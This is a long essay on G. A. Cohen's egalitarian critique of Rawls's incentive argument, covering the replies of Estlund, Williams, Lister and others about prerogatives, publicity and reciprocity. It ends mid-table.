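Cohen still did not oppose all incentive pay in existing societies. Where talented people are determined to work hard only for high rewards, he thought it could be reckless to remove the rewards, because the poor would suffer. Nikolai Bukharin, the Bolshevik leader, told the richer Russian peasants to enrich themselves. Cohen says he would have told them the same, though neither he nor Bukharin thought justice demanded it. Parents may likewise be right to pay a kidnapper. One could even tell legislators that justice to the poor requires them to keep taxes down, given that the talented are unjustly indifferent to the poor.

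Cohen therefore keeps the lax reading as a principle of "damage limitation", which a government can follow to do its best for the worst off when people are not fully just. He finds a similar position in John Stuart Mill, who thought that paying people in proportion to the work they do is unjust when their output depends on natural strength or ability, but "highly expedient" until education has changed people's characters. Rawls held that unjust laws and institutions must be reformed or abolished, however efficient they are. Cohen replies that when powerful people will block a just distribution, it may be better for everyone to leave an unjust one in place.

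Cohen and Rawls could thus vote for the same tax rate, but they would still disagree about whether the people who benefit from it are behaving justly. It is less clear what Cohen would ask of a talented person in an unjust society, where others will go on taking all they can get. He discussed a related question about rich egalitarians in *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, but said at the outset that he would not reach a definite answer. He added that he was a relatively high earner and gave away only a fraction of his income.

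### Equality as a starting point

Rawls has another argument for inequality, which the philosopher Brian Barry developed and Cohen (1995) argued against. Like the reasoning behind the veil of ignorance, it starts from equal shares and then allows inequalities that make everybody better off, but it starts there on the grounds that nobody deserves their talents. Economists call a change that benefits some people and harms none a Pareto improvement.

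Cohen thought the Pareto argument for inequality was inconsistent. He asked how talented people can justly end up with more because of their talents if those talents are too arbitrary to justify unequal shares at the start. Fisher and McClennen (2011) reply in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* that the argument supports only the most equal of the distributions that make everyone better off and that nobody could improve on without harming somebody else. They see no inconsistency in moving from equality to this distribution, since it would be irrational for anyone to prefer the original one.

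Their reply works only if the best distribution is unequal. With the earlier figures for workers and entrepreneurs, each group could have 40 instead of 20 if the entrepreneurs worked just as hard without incentives. Both groups would gain and the distribution would be perfectly equal, so Fisher and McClennen's own test would select it. One could object that this distribution isn't available because the entrepreneurs would refuse to work on those terms, but that raises again the question of whether they may refuse. The objection is also awkward for Fisher and McClennen because they say that the parties to their imagined agreement do not bargain according to "threat advantage", meaning their power to make others worse off by holding out.

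### The basic structure objection

A follower of Rawls can object that Rawls meant the difference principle for the basic structure, whereas Cohen applies it to the doctor's salary negotiation, which takes place within that structure. Rawls can agree that an employer who capriciously appoints one candidate over another acts unjustly, but this does not make the country's laws and markets unjust. By the same reasoning, if tax and property rules satisfy the difference principle, the doctor upholds the principle by complying with them, whatever he asks the hospital for.

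Cohen answered this in *Where the Action Is* (1997), later reprinted with few changes as the third chapter of *Rescuing Justice and Equality*. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (3)* (2009) summarizes his thesis as saying that principles of distributive justice apply to people's "legally unconstrained choices", those the law neither requires nor forbids. Cohen took the idea from feminists, who had long complained that theories of justice ignored what happens within families.

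Cohen's first reply relies on Rawls's passages about fraternity, dignity and daily life, which are hard to understand if just citizens need only obey just rules. Cohen accepts that Rawls could withdraw these passages as careless phrasing, but then Rawls could no longer claim that a society governed by his principles achieves fraternity, or that its members fully realize their moral nature.

Cohen's other reply does not depend on anything Rawls could withdraw so easily. Cohen asks what belongs to the basic structure, and argues that Rawls faces a problem whichever answer he gives.

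Rawls may say that the basic structure includes only coercive institutions, such as property law and taxation. But he began with the basic structure because it profoundly affects people's prospects from birth, and so do customs that no law enforces. In a country whose family law treats the sexes alike, parents might still by custom pay for their sons' education and keep their daughters at home to do the housework. That custom may affect a girl's life more than any tax does. Given Rawls's own reason for caring about institutions, it would be arbitrary to leave the custom out because it is not coercive.

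Alternatively, Rawls may include every institution that has such profound effects. The family then belongs to the basic structure, as the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought it should. Cohen argues that if principles of justice apply to the family, they apply to personal choices too. A law can remain in force while people break it, but a custom of keeping daughters at home exists only because parents keep choosing to do so. Anyone who calls the custom unjust is therefore also criticizing those choices. Rawls then has no obvious ground for exempting the choices that talented people make about pay.

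Some defenders of Rawls accept the restriction to coercive institutions and offer a better reason for it. A New Left Review article on Cohen's political development argues that these institutions are a special case because nobody can escape a society's basic political and economic arrangements. It adds that Cohen admits people are free to act against the morality they have inherited, so a custom does not bind them as a law does. This argument explains why coercion needs its own justification, but it is less convincing as an account of distributive justice. A daughter cannot escape her family's customs either, at least as a child, and her parents' freedom to act differently gives her more reason to complain.

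Rawls can also reply, without drawing a sharp line around the basic structure, that other principles may govern people's choices within it. The parents who neglect their daughter's education may violate a principle of fair treatment within families, and the capricious employer may violate a separate principle for appointments. Neither example shows that the difference principle applies to a salary negotiation. Cohen's dilemma is therefore a strong objection to the view that personal choices cannot affect how just a society is, but a weaker argument that the doctor must take £15,000. *Is the Basic Structure Basic?* (Scheffler 2006) also defends Rawls's focus on institutions and denies that it leads to paltry redistribution or the unrestrained pursuit of selfish interests.

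In *Justice Incentives and Selfishness*, Cohen gives another reason for applying one principle to both laws and salaries. His basic concern was how benefits and burdens end up distributed among individuals, and both rules and choices affect that. He thought it unjust for some people to have more than others through luck rather than through harder work or a different preference between income and leisure. He concluded that justice requires virtually unqualified equality, which Pleasants (2023), in *If You’re an Egalitarian … So What?*, calls a radical view. Rawls judges a distribution by the institutions that produced it, so if the doctor hands back £25,000, Rawls can call him generous and the outcome more equal, but not more just.

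Ronald Dworkin tried to narrow the gap between Rawls's position and Cohen's by suggesting that a Rawlsian government might have a duty, under the difference principle, to encourage an egalitarian ethos. Cohen found the implication very odd. The government would be promoting the ethos because a principle of justice required it, yet if it failed and talented people kept taking all they could get, Rawls would have to say that the distribution was no less just than if it had succeeded.

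## Estlund's reply of 1998: permissible reasons for wanting more pay

Some defenders of Rawls tried to keep the difference principle out of salary negotiations altogether. David Estlund (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, instead agreed with Cohen that a just society needs an ethos, and that this ethos would condemn unbridled egoism and any inequality that results from it. But he argued that many talented people who shared the ethos would still refuse to do their most useful work without high pay, because they would have good reasons for wanting the money.

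Estlund traces Cohen's complaint back to Karl Marx, who thought that liberal politics encourages people to act as egoists wherever the law leaves them alone. Estlund replies that giving people a right against legal interference does not mean condoning everything they do with it. A country can let its citizens insult each other without approving of insults. Likewise, Rawls can hold that a surgeon should be legally free to ask for any salary and still think badly of her if she asks with no thought for the poor.

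### Four kinds of permissible motive

Cohen had already conceded that people have a prerogative to pursue their own interests within reason. Estlund builds on this prerogative but does not defend it himself. If Cohen is right to concede it, some self-interested motives are what Estlund calls "non-tainting", meaning that they do not in themselves make the resulting distribution less just. Estlund thinks Cohen would find it hard to deny that three further kinds of motive are also non-tainting.

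Affection is the permissible reason closest to self-interest. People want money for their children, partners and friends, and Estlund means cases where they care about these people for their own sake, not because their happiness adds to one's own. It would be odd to let a surgeon hold out for a higher salary to buy herself a better piano but forbid her to do so to buy her daughter a piano.

Some moral duties also outweigh the claims of the worst off. Estlund imagines a driver who carelessly ruins a rich neighbour's prize garden. She could spend her free hours producing educational software to give away, but she owes it to her neighbour to spend them repairing the garden.

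Other considerations matter morally without outweighing the claims of the worst off. Estlund draws on the philosopher Peter Singer to show that there is room for these "weak moral factors". Singer argued that people must prevent great harms when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He also considered a milder version, which exempts people who would have to sacrifice anything of moral importance at all. Under this version, someone may keep a promise to a friend even though breaking it would let her prevent a much greater harm. Estlund reasons that if people may sometimes put their own pleasures ahead of the worst off, they may sometimes put a promise first too.

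Cohen could withdraw his original concession, but Estlund replies, it seems rightly, that Cohen would then need reasons at least as strong for rejecting the other three permissions. Still, the four permissions may not be cumulative. A surgeon may be free to favour herself or her daughter up to some amount without being free to favour each of them by that amount. Only duties that outweigh the claims of the worst off, such as the duty to repair the garden, clearly justify more than that amount.

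### Paul, Peter and Pauline

Estlund's main example concerns two brothers who share their family home. Paul earns about $30,000 a year running a small restaurant, which he enjoys. Peter runs the household, which he finds tolerable but burdensome, and he would like to be a musician. Paul has always dreamed of being a doctor in a poor area, and he would do it for about $30,000 if he had only himself to consider. But he will not do it for less than $100,000, because a lower salary would not let Peter pursue his music while still managing the house.

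Paul can work for less but refuses, so his salary is unjust on the strict reading of the difference principle. Yet he is hardly greedy. He already has the more enjoyable job, and Peter's work has long benefited them both, so Estlund thinks it would be unfair of Paul to seek an even better life while Peter's stayed the same. Paul therefore acts partly from affection and partly from a moral consideration, which may or may not outweigh the interests of the worst off.

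The example is awkward for Cohen because he had also used two brothers to explain what fraternity requires. In Cohen's version, the better-off brother had to choose Boston over Chicago because the other brother would do better there. Paul also declines a gain that his brother would not share. If Cohen condemns Paul, he is asking him to be less fraternal to his actual brother for the sake of fraternity among citizens.

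In a second version, Paul is married to Pauline, an accountant who earns about as much as he does. They have two children, and she wants to go to design school and start a line of children's clothing. Again, Paul will become a doctor only for $100,000, because the family needs that much for her to do this. If justice forbids this demand, either Pauline must stay in a less fulfilling job so that Paul can serve the poor, or Paul must give up medicine to avoid getting ahead of her. Cohen had relied on feminist arguments that justice applies within the family, so he can't easily dismiss Pauline's complaint as a private matter.

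Estlund has two replies to the suspicion that the example works only because women so often sacrifice their careers for their husbands, which would not happen in a just society. First, the case of the two brothers does not depend on this. Second, differences between men and women might persist even without unjust pressure. If women more often admired and imitated other women whose achievements were domestic or local, wives would regularly have to settle for less than husbands whose ambitions happened to serve the wider public.

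Cohen has a partial answer to the first case. Paul's $100,000 would support two adults, one of whom does burdensome work for no wage, and Cohen always allowed extra pay that compensates for special burdens. So some of the money might be just, even on the strict reading. This answer would not help with Pauline's case, since she already has a decent job and wants a better one.

### How much inequality would remain

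Estlund adds four shorter cases of people who will do more productive work only for more money. Mary wants to send her children to college. Carl wants to pay for care that would keep his ageing mother in her own home, because the cheaper group home would be lonely. Larry has an expensive artistic hobby, and Sara wants to visit a distant friend as often as he visits her. Estlund asks which of them gives too much weight to their own concerns and too little to equality, but does not claim to know.

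Cohen wanted to show that a just society would have little incentive inequality, so he needs to know how much inequality reasons like Carl's and Sara's would produce. Estlund assumes that completely selfish people living under the difference principle would produce at least as much inequality as people with any other motives, which gives an upper limit. In the earlier example, entrepreneurs had 50 and workers 30 under moderate incentives, but each group could have had 40 if the entrepreneurs had worked as hard without them. If the entrepreneurs asked for more pay only for reasons like Carl's and Sara's, the result would lie between these outcomes, but nobody knows whether it would be closer to 41 and 39 or to 49 and 31.

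More philosophy might show how strong each prerogative is, and more social science might show how much inequality people would produce if they stayed within these prerogatives. Estlund doubts that a public theory of justice should include these answers even if we had them. Rawls's later work requires governments to justify their use of power by reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept, and reasonable citizens may disagree about Carl and his mother. They would still have to settle such questions in their own lives. Estlund admits that appealing to reasonable disagreement can be unsatisfying when the poor are worse off as a result.

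Not knowing the answer is a problem for Cohen, but it does not justify the inequalities Rawls expected. Some of Estlund's cases would also be less common in a just society. In Rawls's just society the government pays for education, so Mary would have less need for a high salary. The government might also pay for the care of Carl's mother, but Larry and Sara would still want more pay.

Estlund concluded that the difference principle allows some inequalities that an adequate theory of justice should condemn, and he looked for a stricter limit on inequality in Rawls's first principle. That principle requires roughly equal political influence, which large fortunes can undermine even if they benefit the poor. For example, the owner of a television station gets so much more out of free speech than a poor citizen does that the poor citizen's freedom of speech loses some of its political value.

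### A reason for a price is not a reason for the highest price

Estlund argues that concern for the worst off is only one of a good citizen's motives and does not always prevail. He cites Rawls's remark that individual duties do not make the ideal of a just society "all controlling". He says that this reply is not the basic structure objection. He is willing to suppose that markets and families belong to the basic structure and that a sense of justice should influence people's economic choices. He also credits Cohen with pointing out that people often alter the basic structure just by working within it.

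Estlund's reply also doesn't defend taking the most one can get. Paul's reservation price is $100,000, and he will stay at the restaurant if the hospital offers less. Suppose the hospital would go as high as $140,000 and Paul bargains until it does. Peter's music doesn't explain any of the extra $40,000. Paul might appeal to self-interest for some of it, but he would have to show that the amount was reasonable, and the hospital's willingness to pay isn't enough to show that. If an AI negotiator can use such reasons at all, they would have to be its principal's reasons.

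Thomas also separates incentives from hard bargaining. He thinks it is a mistake to read Cohen as attacking people who publicly profess Rawls's ideals but secretly drive the hardest bargain they can for their labour, because Rawls's theory does not describe such people.

Estlund's position amounts to a third reading of the difference principle, between the strict and lax readings. Under this reading, people's choices can make an inequality necessary, but only if they have permissible reasons for those choices. The table applies the three readings to four doctors who each ask for $100,000.

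| Why the doctor asks for $100,000 | Strict reading | Lax reading | Permissible reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The burdens of the job would otherwise leave her worse off than others | Necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| He refuses less because his brother could not then pursue music | Not necessary | Necessary | Necessary |
| She refuses less because she cares only about her own wealth | Not necessary | Necessary | Not necessary |
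| She would accept $30,000 but knows the hospital will pay more | Not necessary | Not necessary | Not necessary |

### Cohen's answer and the size of the prerogative

In a footnote published in 2000, which Thomas quotes, Cohen wrote that he would probably accept "some, if not all" of Estlund's criticism. But he denied that Estlund's position was consistent with Rawls's. He called it a substantial revision, "a kind of halfway house between Rawls's view and my own".

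Cohen seems to be right about this. Rawls's list of individual duties does not include moderating one's pay for the sake of the worst off, although Estlund can point to Rawls's remarks on fraternity. The revision would also require Rawls to give up his claim that just institutions are enough to make incomes fair. On Estlund's view, two societies could have the same institutions and incomes, and one could still be less just than the other because its doctors were greedier.

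Cohen kept the prerogative in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), where he wrote that each person has a right to be "something other than an engine for the welfare of other people". Bertram reports that Cohen still held that typical capitalist inequalities vastly exceed what the prerogative could justify, but we cannot infer from this how much inequality would remain among people like Paul.

Several critics objected that once Cohen allows some incentives, he may have no natural place to stop. Thomas thinks this is unfair and suggests a limit on Cohen's behalf: a person's prerogative could weaken as the gap between her and the worst off grows. A doctor who was slightly better off than the poorest workers would then have a stronger case for insisting on extra pay for her family than one who already had ten times as much. If the society had a well-known minimum wage, she could easily judge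 the gap.

Thomas nevertheless rejects this limit. He argues that discretion on a sliding scale is not really discretion, because a better-off person would constantly have to consider how much better off she is than the worst off. He thinks this would bring back, in a subtler form, the excessive demands that the prerogative was supposed to remove. He contrasts the proposal with Scheffler's prerogative, which lets people give their own interests extra weight up to a limit and leaves them free within it.

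But Scheffler's kind of limit can also become tighter as the gap grows. Suppose people may count their own welfare three times as heavily as a stranger's. If $10,000 would add 5 units to a poor family's welfare and 2 units to a moderately paid doctor's, she may keep the money, because her gain counts as 6. If she is already rich and the money would add only 1 unit to her welfare, her gain counts as 3 and she may not keep the money. Thomas's objection therefore seems to apply to Scheffler's prerogative too. Cohen does have a limit, although he would still have to say how much extra weight people may give their own welfare.

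*Cohen's Egalitarian Ethos* (Hayes 2012) sides with Estlund but puts more emphasis on duty. Well-off parents have the same duty as anyone else to secure their children's future, but they have more money to do it with. Social mobility may therefore fall even though no one is selfish. The example is persuasive that the parents' motives aren't selfish, but it also gives a reason to hesitate before calling the outcome just. Rawls ranks fair equality of opportunity above the difference principle, and a poor child who loses a university place to a better-tutored one has much the same complaint whatever motivated the other child's parents.

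### Whether the inequality is just or only permissible

If Paul does nothing wrong, he needs no excuse. But the inequality could still be unjust, since a distribution might be unfair even if nobody acted wrongly in bringing it about.

Estlund defines non-tainting motives as ones that do not damage the justice of a distribution, yet he also writes that deviations from Rawls's two principles are "never just", even when people cause them by using a genuine prerogative. These claims seem to conflict, but they are compatible if institutions have to allow for permissible demands. If the tax system does as well for the worst off as it can, given that people like Paul will ask for $100,000, it satisfies the difference principle and Paul's higher income is just. If the system could do better for the worst off even with people like Paul in it, the shortfall is unjust, no matter who caused it or how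 good their reasons were.

Cohen's 2008 book suggests a different answer. In it, he distinguishes principles of justice from "rules of regulation", which a society adopts partly for the sake of justice and partly for other reasons, such as efficiency and stability. He holds that distributive justice is some kind of equality, and that a society often has good reason to accept inequalities that benefit everyone, even though they make it less just. A prerogative could work the same way. Paul would be free to take the salary, but it would still be unjust that his talents brought him and Peter more than other people had.

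Estlund (2016), in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, questions the distinction this answer depends on. He grants that efficiency and stability would influence the people choosing principles behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. But he thinks Cohen mostly treats it as obvious that such considerations lie outside justice, when justice might be the right balance between them and equality. One could also ask whether prerogatives are part of justice. To exclude them, Cohen would need an argument that does not assume that justice is equality.

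Cohen's later view also weakens his original charge against Rawls. As Kyle Johannsen argues, if the difference principle is only a rule of regulation, Rawls can consistently decline to apply it to personal choices. Cohen could still call Paul's higher income unjust, but only by his own standard of equality, which Rawls never accepted.

Estlund also considers an objection based on "morally bad facts". Suppose a society rejects an arrangement as too expensive, but it is expensive only because people would be selfish or bigoted. If we call that rejection just, we seem to be giving in to vice. Estlund says Cohen never quite made this objection to incentives and complained only that the talented were not in justificatory community with everyone else. That seems to understate Cohen's case, since he also described the talented as unjustly indifferent to the poor.

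Paul's loyalty to his brother is no vice, so the objection does not apply to him, and Cohen has not shown that a just society would pay only the extra that the strict reading allows. The objection still applies to a doctor who would gladly work for $30,000 but holds out for $100,000 because she can. Cohen would say that she acts unjustly, and Estlund's reply offers her no defence.

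## Williams's reply of 1998: rules of justice must be open to public checking

Estlund's reply depends on the difference between a doctor who wants $100,000 so that his brother can pursue music and a doctor who wants it because she can get it. Their colleagues may see only that both ask for the same salary. In "Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity", published the same year as Estlund's article, the philosopher Andrew Williams based an objection to Cohen on this difficulty. He argued that rules of justice must meet a publicity condition: people can know what a rule demands and whether others comply with it. He thought that Cohen's egalitarian ethos fails this condition.

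### What makes a rule public

Williams's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rawls's principles of justice govern the basic structure, which consists of institutions.
2. Institutions are systems of public rules.
3. A rule is public only if people can know that it applies to them, what it requires of them and how far others comply with it.
4. People could not know what an egalitarian ethos requires of them, or how far others comply, if it also makes room for prerogatives and special burdens.
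5. Such an ethos is therefore not part of the basic structure, and Rawls's principles do not require it.

Paula Casal (2021), in *Gender, Social Justice and Publicity*, describes Williams's reply as a revival of the basic structure restriction. It gives Rawls a way out of Cohen's dilemma about where the basic structure ends, because it no longer matters whether a rule is coercive. No law enforces the custom of keeping daughters at home, but the neighbours can see which children go to school. Rawls could count that custom as a public rule and condemn it, and still leave the doctor's salary negotiation alone.

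According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity, a public principle must not depend on anyone's ignorance, as a policy would if it worked only while people misunderstood its purpose. It must also make definite demands, and people must be able to get the facts they need to apply it. A principle fails this test if a surgeon would know her duty only if somebody told her everything about the economy. Others must also be able to verify compliance. Cohen's ethos does not depend on ignorance, since its supporters hold it openly and want everyone to know about it, but it has trouble with definite demands and verification.

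People can verify compliance with a rule without watching individuals. In the encyclopedia's example, they can find out roughly how much litter others drop without knowing who dropped what. Salaries are harder to interpret, because a fall in engineers' pay could mean that engineers were restraining themselves or that universities had trained more of them.

Before Williams used the condition to defend Rawls against Cohen, Rawls had used it to explain why a theory of justice should compare people's shares of primary goods, such as income, rather than their welfare. Nobody can measure welfare accurately, so citizens could not sensibly apply a principle that referred to it. Williams concluded more generally that we should favour theories of justice restricted to "publicly accessible phenomena".

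### One engineer's salary

Suppose Leah designs flood defences and asks her firm for £95,000 a year. Her colleague Omar accepts Cohen's ethos and wonders whether she is complying with it. He knows how much she is asking for, but he would need to know much more to tell.

| What Omar would need to know | Why it matters | What he can easily find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the jobs open to Leah would help the worst off most | She may be in the wrong job at any salary | Her qualifications |
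| The lowest pay at which she could work as well as she does now | She may be able to give up anything above it | Her last salary, if she tells him |
| How tiring or unpleasant she finds the work | Even the strict reading allows extra pay for special burdens | Her hours |
| What she wants the money for | Her prerogative may cover her mother's care but not a third car | What she chooses to mention |
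| How far she already favours herself in other ways | The prerogative has a limit, and she may have reached it | Very little |
| What the firm would do with the money she gave up | The worst off gain nothing if it all goes to rich shareholders | The firm's published accounts |

Even if Omar knew all this, he would still have to decide how much weight Leah may give her own interests, and he and Leah may reasonably disagree about that. Leah knows how tired she is but not how tired other people are, and she has a motive to overestimate her own burdens.

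Suppose that £50,000 would meet Leah's needs, that she deserves between nothing and £15,000 more for her special burdens, and that reasonable people value her prerogative at between nothing and £20,000. Any salary from £50,000 to £85,000 might then comply. Omar can object to £95,000, but if she asks for £80,000 he cannot tell whether she is being scrupulous or greedy. If 100,000 engineers each took £30,000 more than they should, the cost would be £3 billion a year, and Omar could not point to one of them who had clearly done wrong.

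This supports Williams's main claim. He says it is "quite possible" that in typical cases people will lack a public standard precise enough to justify or criticize one another's self-serving behaviour. But an imprecise standard can still condemn extreme demands, and much of the inequality that troubled Cohen in Britain was extreme.

Tax rules are much easier to check publicly. Leah can look up what she owes, and the tax authority can check whether she has paid. But it is much harder to check whether tax rates satisfy the difference principle, which is supposed to guide the choice of rates. Economists disagree about whether a top rate of 40 or 60 percent would leave the worst off with more, and the argument for Lawson's tax cut relied on a disputed premise about this. Williams could answer that citizens only have to obey the tax law, not work out the best rate. Yet Rawls also wants everyone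 to recognize that their institutions are just, and they can't be very confident of this if nobody knows which rate is best. So Rawls has to accept a fairly modest degree of publicity for institutions, and it would be unfair to hold Cohen's ethos to a stricter standard.

### Why checking might matter

Williams gives three reasons for wanting rules of justice to be public. One is political autonomy, by which Rawlsians mean that citizens understand and freely endorse the constraints on them. Leah cannot endorse a limit on her pay if she does not know what it is. This seems true of the exact limit, but she could still endorse the aim of the ethos and do her best to follow it, as people do with other vague duties such as being a good friend.

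Another reason to require checkable rules is stability. Rawls thinks that people are more willing to support arrangements they can see to be just. If they can't tell whether others are doing their part, they may stop doing theirs. This is a prediction about psychology, and it might be false of people who grew up with an egalitarian ethos. Stability is also a practical reason, so Cohen could accept it as a reason for a society to adopt checkable rules but deny that it bears on what justice is.

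The remaining reason, civic friendship, is more awkward for Cohen because it resembles his own ideal of community. Rawls compares citizens who uphold just institutions together to players in an orchestra, who take pride in a good performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that citizens who cannot tell whether others act justly miss part of what is good about acting justly together, just as players who could not hear one another would miss part of what is good about playing together. Cohen wanted rich people to be able to justify their conduct to poor people face to face. But if Leah tells an unemployed man that her job exhausts her, he cannot tell whether she is justifying herself or making an excuse.

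Cohen can say that a community depends more on honesty and trust than on proof, as when friends accept each other's explanations without checking them. But friends know each other well, whereas Leah and the unemployed man may never meet again. An ethos for a society of millions would have to produce trust between strangers who could gain a lot by exaggerating.

### Housework and the war effort

Cohen (2008), in *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, devoted a whole chapter to Williams's argument. He drew a comparison with an ethos of equality in the home, which condemns women having to do more housework than men for no good reason. Suppose a husband refuses to do the washing up because his back hurts. To know whether he is complying with the ethos, his wife would have to know how bad the pain is and compare everything else that each of them does for the household. She may not be able to find this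 out, and he may not be sure himself. Yet it would be strange to conclude that justice does not apply to how they divide the housework. Casal had concluded in an earlier article that justice here requires "good-faith efforts, not omniscience".

Cohen also draws a comparison with Britain during the Second World War, when people expected everyone, as a matter of justice, to "do his bit". Nobody could have stated exactly how much each person had to sacrifice. Many people could not tell whether their neighbours were doing enough, and some could not tell whether they themselves were. Cohen thinks it absurd to reject the wartime ethos for that reason. What mattered was that society as a whole made a reasonably effective good-faith effort.

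These examples show that a vague norm can bind people, though not that every vague norm does, so Williams cannot rely on vagueness alone. The wartime ethos also worked alongside rationing and conscription, which specified what people had to hand over and where they had to report. A peacetime ethos about pay would also work alongside taxation, but it would have to govern decisions that the tax system leaves free by design.

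Racism, which Cohen also discusses in the chapter, seems an especially good comparison because it often depends on hidden motives. A landlord who turns down a black applicant can say that another applicant had better references. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether that was his real reason, but if it wasn't, he has wronged the applicant. The landlord can usually comply by ignoring race, however, whereas Leah has to estimate an amount and may ask for too much even if her motives are perfectly good.

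The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a compromise on Williams's behalf: publicity might matter only when the benefits of a norm do not greatly outweigh the burden on those who follow it. Publicity would then not matter for the husband, who loses only half an hour at the sink, or for wartime sacrifices, which could be large but brought an enormous benefit. When a norm asks for a large sacrifice and the benefit is more modest, people have a stronger claim to know exactly what they owe. Otherwise a conscientious person might take a gruelling job because she did not realize her prerogative allowed her to refuse.

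This compromise protects people from having to change careers, but it may not protect high salaries. The people in Cohen's standard case already do the useful work, so they would not have to change careers. In the earlier example, $10,000 was worth 5 units of welfare to a poor family and 1 to a rich doctor, so the doctor would lose a fifth as much welfare as the family would gain. If that counts as "much smaller", the exception for housework and the war effort also covers the rich doctor, and Williams's objection does not apply to the people Cohen most wanted to criticize.

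### Whether justice has to be public at all

Cohen went further and denied that publicity is a condition of justice. This follows from his distinction between principles of justice and rules of regulation. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* (2009) explains that he thought people choosing rules of regulation should consider publicity and stability, but that neither has any bearing on the nature of justice. A society might sensibly decide against a norm about salaries because nobody could check whether people followed it, but the resulting inequality could still be unjust.

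If two workers do equally hard jobs and have equal needs, but one has twice the other's income because of a mistake that nobody could ever discover, the difference still seems unfair. Rawls would reply that he wants principles citizens can use publicly to judge their institutions, not a description of fairness from the point of view of someone who knows everything. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cohen thought that political philosophy asks what we should think, "even when what we should think makes no practical difference".

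Cohen also argued that no fact can be part of the ultimate justification of a principle. If a principle holds only because of some fact, he said, a deeper principle must explain why that fact matters. By this argument, a principle that depends on people's inability to read each other's minds cannot be basic. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews cites an objection by Thomas Pogge and Samuel Freeman, two defenders of Rawls. A principle can include a condition, in the form "if the facts are like this, do that", and such a principle holds whether or not the condition is met. A follower of Williams could therefore propose that where people cannot verify one another's motives, justice requires only public rules. Cohen might find this implausible, but he would have to argue against it with examples such as the housework, because he could not dismiss it just for mentioning a fact.

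The examples seem to me to favour Cohen on the general question, since most people do call hidden discrimination unjust.

But Williams can still defend the narrower claim that citizens may not blame or pressure one another over a standard none of them can apply.

### Consumers, and a more modest kind of publicity

Lippert-Rasmussen (2008), in *Publicity and Egalitarian Justice*, considers extending Cohen's criticism from talented workers to consumers, whose purchases together also shape the distribution of income. If the difference principle governs Leah's salary, it is hard to see why it should not govern her shopping. She would then need to know whether buying a cheap imported coat or an expensive local one does more for the worst off. Her shopping would be even harder to check than her salary, so the extension makes Williams's charge more serious.

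Lippert-Rasmussen nevertheless sides with Cohen on the main points. He doubts that Rawls accepts a publicity condition strict enough to rule out Cohen's reading of the difference principle, and he finds it hard to see how Rawls's reasons for valuing publicity could support such a strict condition. He also argues that some versions of the difference principle forbid incentive inequalities but still satisfy a suitably modest publicity condition.

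Rawls's list of individual duties gives some support to the doubt about him, because it includes helping people in serious need at little loss to oneself. What counts as little loss is vague, and a passer-by can easily exaggerate the loss. Williams could reply that this duty is not one of the principles for institutions, so it need not be public. But then Cohen could describe restraint over pay as another individual duty of the same kind. Leah would have just as much reason to moderate her demands as if restraint were required by a principle for institutions.

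Casal proposes to meet Williams's condition by restating the ethos as more precise rules. In an invented example, engineers might have a custom of asking for no more than three times the minimum wage and of publishing their salaries. Omar could then check Leah's compliance in a minute without asking about her mother or her state of mind. Such a rule is cruder than the ethos, because it sets the same limit for an exhausted engineer as for one who loves the job, and it permits a person who would happily work for half the limit to demand all of it. Casal regards her result as only a partial victory for Cohen, because Rawlsians could strengthen their theory by adopting such rules.

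### Assurance that others comply

Leah might accept all this and still hesitate to be the only engineer who takes less. In a 2020 article on the dispute between Williams and Cohen, Andrew Lister argued that some duties of justice have a reciprocity condition, so they bind a person only if others also do their part. On this view, publicity matters because it can give people assurance that others are doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Lister among others, this assurance lets someone who makes a considerable sacrifice know that people who ignore the rules are not exploiting her, and that she would be free riding on everyone else's efforts if she stopped.

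Lister considers reciprocity part of social justice itself, if justice concerns how members of a society treat one another and not just how much each ends up with. Because he does not regard reciprocity merely as a way of keeping people motivated, his view is harder for Cohen to set aside as a point about rules of regulation. It fits well with Rawls's idea of society as a scheme of cooperation, since a person's fair share of a common effort may depend on whether such an effort exists.

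One difficulty is that the poor have not let Leah down. If her colleagues take all they can get, they fail to do their part, but the unemployed man loses when she copies them. Cohen's band of kidnappers raises the same problem, because no member can excuse himself by saying that the others would hold the child anyway. Lister accepts that some duties hold whatever others do, and argues that this is because people owe them to third parties as well as to the person most directly affected. For example, a man who suffers a racial insult may not answer with another, because that would also wrong people who never insulted him. Lister denies that the duty at stake in accepting a market wage is unconditional in this way. Someone who thinks that Leah owes restraint to the poor, and not to her fellow engineers, has reason to disagree.

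Even if Lister is right, assurance may require much less than Williams wanted. Leah needs reasonable evidence that most of her colleagues are making an effort, and published salaries might provide it. She does not need to know whether each colleague has correctly weighed his needs and burdens. And if the shared principles of Rawls's well-ordered society included an egalitarian ethos, Leah would have some assurance before she saw any salaries.

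A private sale offers less evidence than a profession's pay. Tom doesn't know that Maria would take $600 for the piano, and hiding this is part of her brother's skill. Whether an AI negotiator would be easier to check depends partly on who can see its instructions. Lister defends talented people who accept market wages, but he allows that some other forms of exploitation may be wrong whatever anyone else does. His conclusion therefore does not automatically apply to the brother, who used Tom's deadline to push up the price and would need a separate argument that this was not one of those forms.

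## Replies about freedom, offers and reciprocity, 2000 to 2020

Cohen's ethos applies to which job people take as well as to the pay they ask for. Several critics objected that this leaves people too little freedom to choose their work. Other replies concern whether extra pay is offered or demanded, and when one person may use another's needs to get a better price.

### The doctor who would rather garden

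In *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, Cohen imagines a woman with the skill to be either a doctor or a gardener. Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, calls her Sarah. She would most like to be a doctor on £50,000 a year, then a gardener on £20,000, and last a doctor on £20,000, though medicine would be no hardship for her. Because her society needs doctors, everyone else would most like her to practise medicine for £20,000, but they would rather pay her £50,000 to do it than have her work as a gardener.

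The table compares the three packages on three tests. Equality rules out advantages that come from luck, such as being born with a talent. The Pareto test rules out a package if everyone would prefer another one. Freedom of occupation rules out forcing people into particular jobs.

| Package | Sarah's ranking | Everyone else's ranking | Equality | Pareto | Freedom |
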